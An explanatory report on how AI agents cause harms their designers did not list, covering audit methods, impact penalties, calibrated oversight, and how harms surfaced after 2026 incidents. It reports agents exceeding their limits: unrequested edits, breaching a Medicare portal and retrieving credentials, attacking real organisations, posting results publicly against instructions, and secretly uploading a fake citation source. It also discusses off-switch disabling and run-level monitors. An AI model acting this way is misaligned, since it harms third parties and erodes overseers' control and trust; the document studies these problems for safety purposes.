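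A person judged ten of these cases without seeing the verdicts and agreed with seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the person didn't count as a change. Lim and Neo kept the stricter rule, which counts a change to any file. When the ten cases are weighted to represent all 300 audits in the scenario, the person would have confirmed an estimated 55% of the flagged cases. If that held for each model, Kimi's 31 cases would fall to about 17. Ten verdicts are far too few for a reliable correction, but they show how much a rate can depend on whether an unrequested comment counts as damage.

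The other two scenarios tested whether agents would use a colleague's login details or get around a lock on a file. Each model had the highest rate in a different scenario, so a ranking based on one scenario would have been misleading.

#### How far the real sessions help

The sessions supply details that a test author probably wouldn't invent, such as a half-finished plan and a user's habits of phrasing. But the researchers chose the behaviour in advance, and the auditor steers each session towards it. The 31% rate in the questions scenario therefore doesn't mean that agents make unrequested edits after 31% of real questions. In some audits, the agent never had an opportunity to show the behaviour.

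Lim and Neo also had a broader judge score every audit from 1 to 10 for how far the agent exceeded the user's wishes. About seven in ten audits scored 1, and the three models' averages were between 1.38 and 1.53. This judge could detect an unrequested action unrelated to the scenario. But it checks only for actions beyond what the user wanted, so it would miss harm from an action the user requested.

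The auditor also invents the tools' responses without a full copy of the project, so it may leave out damage to a distant part of the program, as the simulated tools in OpenAI's test of Codex might. Comparisons between models also need some caution, because Claude Code produced all the original sessions but none of the tested models is a Claude model, and the auditor and judges belong to the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

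Testers could let the simulated user continue without steering and have a separate reviewer look for anything unexpected. OpenAI's deployment simulation is unsteered, but it stops after one response. Longer unsteered sessions would be closer to real use, but each discovery would take more work because most sessions would probably contain nothing of interest.

### Whether the judge can recognise the harm

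Language models have broad knowledge of what people dislike, so they are more promising judges of unlisted harms than a fixed rule. In the spa booking tests by Zhou and colleagues, models with thinking enabled usually recognised the danger when asked directly whether to proceed. But that question hints at a possible problem, and a judge reading hundreds of ordinary actions has to notice the problem without a hint. AutoElicit's evaluator also gets a hint, because it receives the suggested harm along with the summary of the run.

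The AutoElicit researchers checked 50 runs that the evaluator had labelled harmless for missed harms, and agreed with 98% of the labels. This is good evidence that the evaluator rarely misses harms that security researchers would recognise in such runs, but it can't show how often the evaluator and the researchers missed the same harms.

A better test would plant side effects of kinds that the judge's instructions don't mention and measure what share of them the judge reports. Testers could then use that share in the calculation for clean runs, as the calendar team did with its planted leaks. The result would still be too optimistic if nobody thinks to plant the harms that are hardest to recognise.

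| Method | What testers no longer have to list | What they still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| AutoElicit | Requests that trigger a harm | Starting tasks and general types of harm |
| Separate pass over the run | Unwanted effects of each task | A record in which the effect appears |
| Continuation audits | Details of the working situation | A behaviour to steer towards |

The methods cover different gaps, so testers could combine them by rewording requests inside continued sessions and reviewing every run for unrequested effects. They would still miss effects that the test doesn't record, such as the choir's cold hall. To find that one before release, they would have to connect the test to the hall's heating system or ask somebody who works there.

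## Can an agent avoid harms that its designers did not list?

Designers and testers can both overlook a harm. An agent might still avoid it by treating any unnecessary change to its surroundings as a possible harm. Similarly, a considerate house guest leaves the furniture where it is without knowing which chair is an heirloom.

Some methods build in this caution by penalizing the agent for changing its surroundings, and others let it learn from people what it may change. Researchers developed most of these methods in small grid worlds around 2020 and have only recently adapted them to agents built on language models.

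### Paying for change

The simplest method subtracts an impact penalty from the agent's reward. In the version by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

*r* − β × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state the agent has brought about, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* departs from *s*′, and the weight β sets how heavily the departure is penalized. The designer doesn't have to mention vases or rugs. The penalty discourages changes without forbidding them, so an agent asked for an omelette will still break eggs if the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

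The designer has to choose *d* carefully. An obvious choice is to charge the agent whenever it can no longer get back to the baseline state. But this charge is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that has to break something has no reason to stop there. Krakovna and colleagues therefore introduced relative reachability, which counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

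*d*(*s*; *s*′) = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

*R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can reach *x* and 0 if it can't. In another version, it gets smaller as the number of steps needed to reach *x* grows.

A robot is in a room of six squares, arranged in two rows of three. It starts in the top left square and has to reach the top right one, and a vase stands in the square between them. The robot earns 10 points for arriving and loses 1 point per move. It can go straight through the vase in two moves or around it in four.

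To compute the penalty, we count the possible states of the room. There are 11, because the robot can be in any of five squares while the vase is intact and occupies the sixth, and in any of the six once the vase is broken. The robot can reach all 11 states from the start, but only six after breaking the vase.

| Route | Moves | Task reward | States lost | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 2 | 8 | 5 of 11 | 8 − 0.45β |
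| Around the vase | 4 | 6 | None | 6 |

The two routes are equally good when 8 − (5/11)β = 6, which gives β = 4.4. With a lower weight the robot breaks the vase, and with a higher one it goes around. (The calculation charges the robot once, at the moment the vase breaks.)

Suppose rubble slows the robot down in the bottom row, so that it loses 12 points by going around instead of 4. The robot never takes the detour, because it would end with −2 points and standing still earns 0. It breaks the vase while 8 − (5/11)β is above 0, which is true for weights below β = 17.6, and stands still at higher weights. With a weight between 4.4 and 17.6, the robot therefore spares the vase when the detour loses few points and breaks it when the detour would lose more points than the task earns. An agent could treat a vase and an egg differently in this way without any information about either.

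Krakovna and colleagues tested their measure, relative reachability, in the box-pushing world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Pushing the box in any direction makes the starting state unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. An agent penalised only for making the starting state unreachable therefore pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, the agent took a longer route that kept the box out of the corner, because a box there makes far more states unreachable.

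### What to compare the world with

The penalty depends just as much on the baseline. Each of the usual choices can give the agent a reason to do something strange.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with... | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world as it found it | It takes a diner's sushi off a conveyor belt, because eating the sushi would change the room |
| Inaction | the world as it would be had the agent never acted | It rescues a vase from the end of a belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
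| Stepwise inaction | the world as it would be had the agent skipped only its latest action | It leaves a door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

In 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with a relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty led the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt, because it kept being penalised for an intact vase that would have broken if it had done nothing. Stepwise inaction avoided both problems, and the researchers favoured it at the time.

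Stepwise inaction has trouble with delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whatever the agent does next, so by the time it lands, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is to predict what would happen after each action if the agent then did nothing. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows why this isn't enough, using an example in which an agent must open a door to leave the house and a vase will break if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, so once outside, it gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends comparing with what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the beginning. Depending on the measure of change, that can bring back the problem with the rescued vase.

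It isn't always clear what "doing nothing" means, either. For a car on a winding road, letting go of the wheel at almost any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee on the seats is no worse than a crash, so the penalty wouldn't discourage it. A better default would be to keep following the road, but someone has to work out a suitable default for each kind of agent.

### Keeping other goals possible

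Reachability treats every state as equally valuable. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue goals other than its task. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, and the agent receives

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

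*R* is the task reward, *a* is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most that the agent could still earn from auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and one of them is to put flowers in the vase. Breaking the vase reduces that goal's value to 0 and doesn't change the others, so the penalty is λ × 10/30, or λ/3.

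The formula penalizes gains as well as losses because Turner and colleagues were concerned about agents avoiding shutdown. An agent that disables its own off-switch can pursue nearly every goal better than one that is about to be switched off, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch. They tested the off-switch case along with four other situations.

| Test | Attainable utility | Relative reachability | No penalty |
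|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid pushing a crate into a corner | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Avoid bumping into a person | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Leave the off-switch alone | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Rescue a vase without putting it back | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Leave a moving pallet alone | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The agent in the second column could look nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses, so the table is better evidence for those two choices than for auxiliary goals.

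More surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be random. The experiments normally used 30 of them, but five were enough. Random goals work because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. Spilled paint, for instance, is a problem for any goal that requires a clean factory floor.

The 2020 method by Krakovna and colleagues is based on a similar idea, that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. The agent gets extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state of the world:

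extra reward = β × average over tasks *i* of γ^max(*nᵢ*, *nᵢ*′)

Here *nᵢ* is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task *i* from where it is now, *nᵢ*′ is the number an idle agent would need, and γ is slightly below 1, so slower tasks give less reward. (The full version also weights this reward by the chance that the current task ends at that step.) Because the formula uses the larger of the two numbers, the agent can't get more reward by making a task easier than it would be for an idle agent. Without that comparison, the agent has a reason to take the diner's sushi, since some future task might involve sushi.

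In a world without chance events, the method gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability. In the six-square room, if delays carry no penalty, breaking the vase leaves 6 of 11 future tasks possible and going around it leaves all 11, so the agent's choice again changes at β = 4.4.

The table gives the average number of unwanted events per run. The last two columns are from puzzles in which the agent collects coins and may trap boxes against walls.

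| Extra reward for... | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Boxes trapped, of 2 | Boxes trapped, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no idle agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to compute |
| Future tasks, with idle agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to compute |
| Future tasks, with idle agent, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

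The exact method prevented every unwanted event, but it ran out of memory when the puzzle grew from two boxes to three. The approximate version, which used a small neural network, still trapped about one box per run in the larger puzzle.

### Learning from people which changes matter

The penalties above can't distinguish a change people welcome from one they hate. Several methods get this information from people, by asking them or by looking at what they have already done.

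Zhang, Durfee and Singh's agent treats every feature it may not have permission to change as locked, and asks the user only when every plan would change at least one of them. According to a survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent can ask about only a few features, so it picks those for which a wrong choice of question could have the worst consequences.

Suppose a robot can deliver a box by crossing a rug, moving a vase or leaving a door open. If there is also a clear route, it takes that route without asking. Otherwise it asks about the rug, the vase and the door, but not about the curtains, because no plan involves them. Locking event titles would also have kept the choir's hall warm, but if the calendar assistant had asked to tidy them, the user might well have said yes.

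In their 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues have the agent learn a penalty for harm. The agent collects information about harm from feedback or by exploring on its own. The feedback can be a penalty signal, approval of an action, a correction or a demonstration of a better way to do the task. The agent then trains a model to predict the penalty in situations it hasn't met, and makes a new plan. After a complaint about a muddy rug in the living room, for example, a robot can also avoid the rug in the hall.

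The new plan must stay within the slack, as in the 2020 method. The 2022 paper adds a way to estimate the smallest slack that avoids the harm. If the detour takes two seconds longer than the route over the rug, that slack is 2 points. A slack is easier to explain to a user than a weight, because a slack of 2 points means "up to two seconds slower", while the effect of a weight of β = 4.4 depends on the room. However, feedback usually comes after the robot has dirtied at least one rug, and it can be biased because it covers only the situations that the user or the robot happened to encounter.

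An agent can sometimes learn what people want before it does anything. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that people have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before a robot arrives. Suppose Alice has crossed a room 20 times, and someone who didn't care about the vase in the middle would knock it over on 30% of crossings. If Alice didn't care, the chance of the vase still standing would be 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250, so an intact vase is strong evidence that she avoids it. The algorithm compares many possible preferences and picks those most likely to have produced the room as the robot found it.

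| Situation | Penalty for any change from the start | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the robot's shortest path | Spares it | Spares it | Spares it |
| A toy train runs through the room | Breaks the train | Spares it | Spares it |
| Alice has been harvesting apples | Harvests nothing | Harvests nothing | Continues the harvest |
| The train will soon need a battery | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Supplies the battery |
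| A vase stands where Alice never walks | Spares it | Spares it | Breaks it |

In the toy-train room, the agent with the simple penalty broke the train immediately to keep it in one place. The robot had no instruction to harvest apples or replace the battery, so those two tests show that inferred preferences can also lead an agent to act usefully. The last row shows the method's main limitation. If Alice never goes near a vase, it would be intact whether or not she cared about it, so its condition is no evidence about her preferences. People would also be least likely to tell a robot about the things they never come close to breaking.

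Shah and colleagues gave their agent a hand-written list of features and complete knowledge of how the room works, which they call unrealistic assumptions. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones. Its algorithm reproduced a skill in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using a single state sampled from an expert's behaviour. MuJoCo is a much harder setting than a grid, but reproducing a skill doesn't show that the algorithm can infer which objects to leave alone.

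### Harms missing from the description

Saisubramanian and colleagues object in their survey that these methods depend heavily on how well the agent's description of a state matches the world. In the six-square room, for example, if the description leaves out the vase, it includes only the robot's position. There are then six states instead of 11, and the robot can reach all six after either route. The penalty is 0 for both routes, so the robot goes through the vase however heavily the penalty is weighted.

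Leaving the vase out of the description affects the other methods too. No auxiliary goal or future task can involve the vase, and the agent can't ask about it or learn about it from Alice's habits. An agent that learns from feedback would have to attribute Alice's complaint to the square it was in, so it might avoid that square forever, even after she moved the vase.

An incomplete description can lead an agent to avoid one harm by causing another. If the description includes the vase but not a white rug on the bottom row, a penalty weight above 4.4 makes the robot drive across the rug with muddy wheels. Designers leave out details that seem irrelevant to the task, so the general penalty is likely to miss many of the harms it was supposed to cover.

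The objection is weaker for agents that work from images or other rich observations. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) studied SafeLife agents that saw the green patterns around them but had no information that the patterns mattered. They trained a network to compress what the agent saw into one number and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. The table compares these agents with ones trained by the same algorithm on the task reward alone.

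| SafeLife task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, with other cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of the ordinary agent's |
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, many green patterns | 63% | Lower |

This is the best evidence that a general penalty can protect something its designers never named to the agent, with little loss of task performance. However, the agents played levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of different levels. On two of the four tasks, a simple penalty for any change from the starting board prevented more damage but also reduced the reward. The patterns were also visible to the agents, whereas a calendar assistant could not learn that Bob collects his children at 3 p.m. by watching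 its user.

Even with a perfect description, relative reachability would barely penalize a car for splashing a pedestrian. The pedestrian eventually dries and the car can still drive anywhere, so hardly any state has become unreachable. Methods that preserve the agent's own options are much better suited to preventing broken vases than to preventing harms that annoy or frighten other people and leave no lasting trace. The work by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues on considering effects on others is partly a response to this problem.

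When an agent can't represent a harm, people can sometimes change its surroundings to prevent it. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping in their 2022 paper. The robot shares examples of the routes it would take, and if a person sees that one crosses the rug, they can roll the rug up. The robot then makes a new plan without needing to represent dirt. Companies already rearrange buildings for robots, though usually to improve the robots' performance. Amazon, for example, covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare. Environment shaping works even for a very simple robot, but someone has to foresee the harm from the examples, and it doesn't work on a public street, which the robot's owner can't rearrange.

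### Too much caution and too many states

Too heavy a penalty can stop an agent from doing its task. In the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for reaching the goal was therefore exactly λ, the penalty weight, and the reward was 1. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. The SafeLife agents stopped moving when the weight was high enough.

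Choosing the weight is hard for a designer who doesn't know what the harm is. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure that included the side effect. This is a fair test of a method's best performance, but a designer with such a measure could put the harm in the reward and wouldn't need a general penalty. The 2020 experiments used a more realistic rule, keeping the highest weight at which the agent still did its task. In the room with the rubble, that rule gives a weight just under 17.6, which would also protect the vase in the room without rubble. But following the rule means accepting any delay short of failure, which may be more than users want.

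Computing the penalty is also difficult in large worlds. Exact relative reachability requires the distance between every pair of states. That is 121 pairs for the six-square room, but a billion billion for a world with a billion states, and SafeLife has billions of states. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote in 2019 that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. A year later, a single learned auxiliary goal made the computation manageable in SafeLife, but SafeLife is still a grid with a fixed set of moves. An assistant that writes emails has no comparable list of states, and its possible actions include every sentence it could write.

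### Caution for agents built on language models

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility to such agents by replacing auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be any programs that give an action a score. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be, *U*(*a*). One of the options is always a cautious default, *a*₀. The penalty is how much the overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for the default:

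Δ(*a*) = Σ|*qᵢ*(*a*) − *qᵢ*(*a*₀)|

The agent then takes the action with the highest *U*(*a*) − λΔ(*a*). Suppose the calendar assistant can send Bob a full explanation of the new time, send him only the time, or leave a draft for the user to check. The numbers below are invented.

| Action | Usefulness | Overseers' difference from the draft | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a full explanation | 9 | 8 | 9 − 8λ |
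| Send only the new time | 7 | 1 | 7 − λ |
| Leave a draft (default) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When λ is below about 0.29, the assistant sends the full explanation, which mentions the medical appointment. Between about 0.29 and 4, it sends only the time, and at 4 or above, it leaves a draft.

The designer doesn't have to guess λ, because it adjusts during use:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm that the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. With α at 10% and η at 0.1, one harmful action raises λ by 0.09 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions therefore cancel out one harmful action, and the rate of harm settles near one in ten.

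Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average loss over the first *T* actions. It is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*T*

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is the weight at which the agent always chooses the default. If λ̄ is 4 and λ₀ is 0, the extra term is 4.1 percentage points after 1,000 actions and 0.41 after 10,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, so distribution shift doesn't break it.

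They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can lie, steal and hurt people to get ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played one of the games while five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each watching for a different kind of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty or unfairness.

| Setting | Violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
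| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most harmless option | 0% | 35.0 |

The rates stayed close to the targets, and a moderate target did not reduce the player's reward. Each figure comes from only ten runs of 100 steps. In another experiment, weaker models oversaw a coding agent that sometimes had secret instructions to do harm. The rate of harm again stayed near the target, though the agent solved fewer problems. That experiment tested control over a hostile agent, so it is only indirect evidence about side effects.

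The guarantee applies only to harm that somebody records. If the assistant moves a meeting and Bob can't collect his children, but nobody tells the system, the loss is 0 and λ goes down. An unnoticed side effect therefore makes the agent slightly less cautious. The proof also assumes that the default does no harm, but leaving a draft unsent would leave Bob waiting alone at noon. In the games, Overman and Bayati chose the default by counting violations from a known list, so the experiment doesn't test the method on harms that nobody had listed. They acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average.

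Designers can instead classify what each tool does, without predicting the harm it could cause. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, every tool in a simulated office has a label:

- pure, if it only computes something
- read, if it looks at the world without changing it
- write, if it makes a change that someone can correct later
- destructive, if nobody can take the change back

Each tool's label sets a rule for using it. The agent must read the current state before a write and get the user's confirmation before a destructive action. Sending an email counts as destructive, even though it only adds a message to a mailbox, because it can't be undone once the recipients have read it. This is close to the idea behind relative reachability, but someone labels each tool, which avoids computations over billions of states.

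After training on examples that follow these rules, a small model, Qwen3-4B, completed 99% of familiar kinds of task, up from 53%. With shopping tools it had never seen, it completed 83% of tasks, up from 74%. Its caution transferred less well than its skill. It asked for confirmation much less often when the tools' names changed, seemingly because it had learned to associate asking with particular names. Adding the labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little.

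Companies can also enforce such rules outside the model. The paper cites a 2026 study by Li, which found that leading agents repeated an action in 56 to 74% of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. A customer could be charged twice as a result. Giving each request a unique key lets the service detect and ignore duplicates, even if its designers have not listed the harm a duplicate would do. In one comparison, this reduced the rate of repeats from 28% to 4%.

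The labels describe an action's effect on the calendar or the mailbox, not on the people who depend on them. Moving a meeting is labeled a write because the user can move it back, so the assistant may do it without asking. But if the new time keeps Bob from picking up his children, they may have waited at school for an hour before anyone moves the meeting back.

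## How do harms come to light once a system is in use?

Suppose the calendar assistant moves a meeting and, as a result, Bob's children wait an hour at school. Bob finds out the same afternoon. The user who agreed to the new time may never hear of it, and the company that built the assistant has only a log entry for a successful change. Before anyone can fix the problem, Bob has to realise that an AI assistant suggested the time and complain to the user, the user has to pass the complaint on to the company, and an engineer has to trace the problem to its cause in the assistant.

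Some harms drop out at every step. If half of the people harmed realise that the assistant was involved, one in five of them complains, one in ten users passes the complaint on, and engineers can trace half of what reaches them, the company can act on

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005

or one harm in 200. The figures are invented, but four uncertain steps in a row will usually leave a small number.

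### What users notice and report

User feedback includes complaints, ratings and corrections, such as moving a meeting back to its original time. It can reveal harms that no engineer thought of, because the person complaining decides what counts as a harm. But most feedback comes from users, and Bob isn't a user, so he never sees the rating button under the assistant's reply. The company could give him a way to object by adding a line to each email saying that an AI assistant suggested the new time, with a link for objections.

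Users who notice a side effect may also choose to tolerate it. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) gives detailed results from what appears to be the online survey Saisubramanian described in her 2021 talk, although the paper reports 180 valid responses for each machine and she reported 183.

| Side effect | Respondents willing to tolerate it |
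|---|---|
| A household robot sprays water on the wall while cleaning | 77% |
| A self-driving car takes potholes fast | 88% |
| A self-driving car brakes hard at stop signs | 57% |

About half of the respondents in each group said the side effects would not change their trust in the system. Another 34% in the robot group and 43% in the car group said their trust might suffer if nobody reduced the effects over time. So a company could hear little from its customers at first and still lose their trust later.

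The survey had no question about whether people would report anything, so that is only a guess. The respondents were paid online workers over 30 who were imagining the machines. They answered as owners and passengers, and a pedestrian might be less tolerant of a splash than a passenger is of a bumpy ride.

### Monitoring an agent's actions

If a system logs its actions, the company can find some harms before anyone complains. A program or a second AI model can read the log during a run and stop the agent if needed. The simplest monitors check one action at a time, so they can miss harms that appear only across a sequence of actions. For example, if an agent moves the same meeting nine times in a day, something is probably wrong, even though each move looks normal on its own.

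OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company came to monitor whole runs. It had given some staff access to an unreleased model that could work on one problem for very long periods. During this internal use, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and it paused access.

One of its examples comes from an internal evaluation, not from staff use. The model was asked to find a faster way to train a small language model and told to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. It found a real improvement, but it also posted the result on the public site GitHub, as the benchmark's rules ask participants to do. The public post was a side effect, and the model still completed its assigned task. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries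 cite it.

OpenAI then trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and added a monitor that reads the whole run. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model's commands kept freezing, so it tried to stop every program on the machine that it had permission to stop. That case's low rating was partly due to luck, because the attempt timed out.

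OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It gives no dates for the incidents and no detection rates, so outsiders can't work out how long OpenAI took to notice the problems or how well the monitor works.

### How long discovery took in 2026

Other cases from 2026 do have dates. They happened during training and testing, before any customer had the model, but they affected organisations outside the developer. In two of them, the developer found the harm only because a more conspicuous incident led it to look. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates that incident, a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models, to July. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic then reviewed old runs.

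OpenAI's review found that one of its agents had gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened in June during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The agent was asked to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions using published statistics, so opening non-public files was a side effect of the task. The review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

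Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents the Australian government released. OpenAI's agent entered the government health portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and on 10 September it emailed the public tips mailbox of Services Australia, the responsible agency. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, but the prime minister's office learned of the incident only on 19 September. The public heard on 24 September, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would also examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach.

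OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Even after this delay, its first account, the September email, reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this and described the incident as low impact. OpenAI acknowledged in a later statement that the agent had in fact retrieved credentials, according to IT-Online's summary in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

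Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its Claude models had to break into fictional companies. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the test environment. In three incidents, the earliest in April, the models gained access to the systems of real organisations.

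These harms are less clearly side effects than the harm in the Medicare case, because the models did the kind of thing the testers had asked for, but to the wrong targets. The clearest side effect was on a security company that Claude had not targeted and did not know existed.

Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents. The evidence had been in Anthropic's logs all along, and in four runs against the same company, the model's written reasoning even identified the company as real. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

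A third case is a more typical side effect. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes a model that OpenAI asked for the names of lakes above a certain size. The model found the correct answer, then, without the user's knowledge, uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May 2026. The case seems to be the same one that The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates to a test in October 2025.

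| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to telling those affected | Discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days |
| Anthropic's earliest incident | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 6 days |
| File uploaded as a citation | 206 to 236 days | Not reported | 114 days |

The ranges are there because the accounts give only the month of some events. Once Anthropic knew about its incidents, it disclosed them much faster than OpenAI did, but it took longer to discover them than OpenAI took to discover the Medicare incident. Three cases are too few to give a meaningful average. They also understate the usual delay, because an incident from last year that nobody has found yet can't appear in the table.

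OpenAI has since set itself deadlines in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published on 16 September with six reports, including the one about the lakes. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, but complex cases have no fixed timetable. The Medicare incident would probably have counted as complex, since that category includes cases where the company may have to notify outsiders.

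The law requires little reporting of moderate side effects. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025. The code of practice that OpenAI signed under the Act sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a case in which agents filled a wiki with their own posts fits neither category cleanly. The Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, do not apply yet. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 15 days start when the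 developer discovers the incident, so the deadline does not shorten the months before discovery. A misdirected calendar email would meet none of these thresholds.

### Harms that monitoring misses

A monitor can react only to what is in the log. When a model moves Bob's meeting to 3 p.m., the log contains the time, the title and the attendees, but nothing about a school. OpenAI's monitor looks for signs that a model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, and moving the meeting bypasses neither.

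Even a complete log may not settle whether an action was harmful. OpenAI's review also found that its agents had retrieved survey statistics from a reporting system of the Victorian Department of Health. According to IT-Online's summary, it is unclear how far this information should have been accessible, because that depends on the access policies of the agency running the system. A log of the agents' actions would not include those policies.

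People outside the company can fill some of these gaps, but they often can't tell what caused the harm. In June, moderators of a German wiki began deleting pages that AI agents had posted, according to Fortune (2026). The public got an explanation in September, when outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. The posts might have drawn much less attention on a busy wiki.

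Someone can also remove a harm without the developer hearing of it. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude uploaded something to a public software library, and the library's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour. Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own review in July. Similarly, Bob might move the meeting back and assume the user had been careless.

Some damage is permanent, however quickly people find it. OpenAI could close the GitHub post, but other participants had already read it. For harms like this, monitoring protects only the people the system would have affected next.

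### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a company first gives the system to a small group, then expands access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's long-horizon model was still in limited internal use when the problems appeared, so the company could pause it without withdrawing a product from customers. Developers can use simulated conversations to forecast some common misbehaviour before release, but a first stage also exposes the system to real calendars and the people who depend on them.

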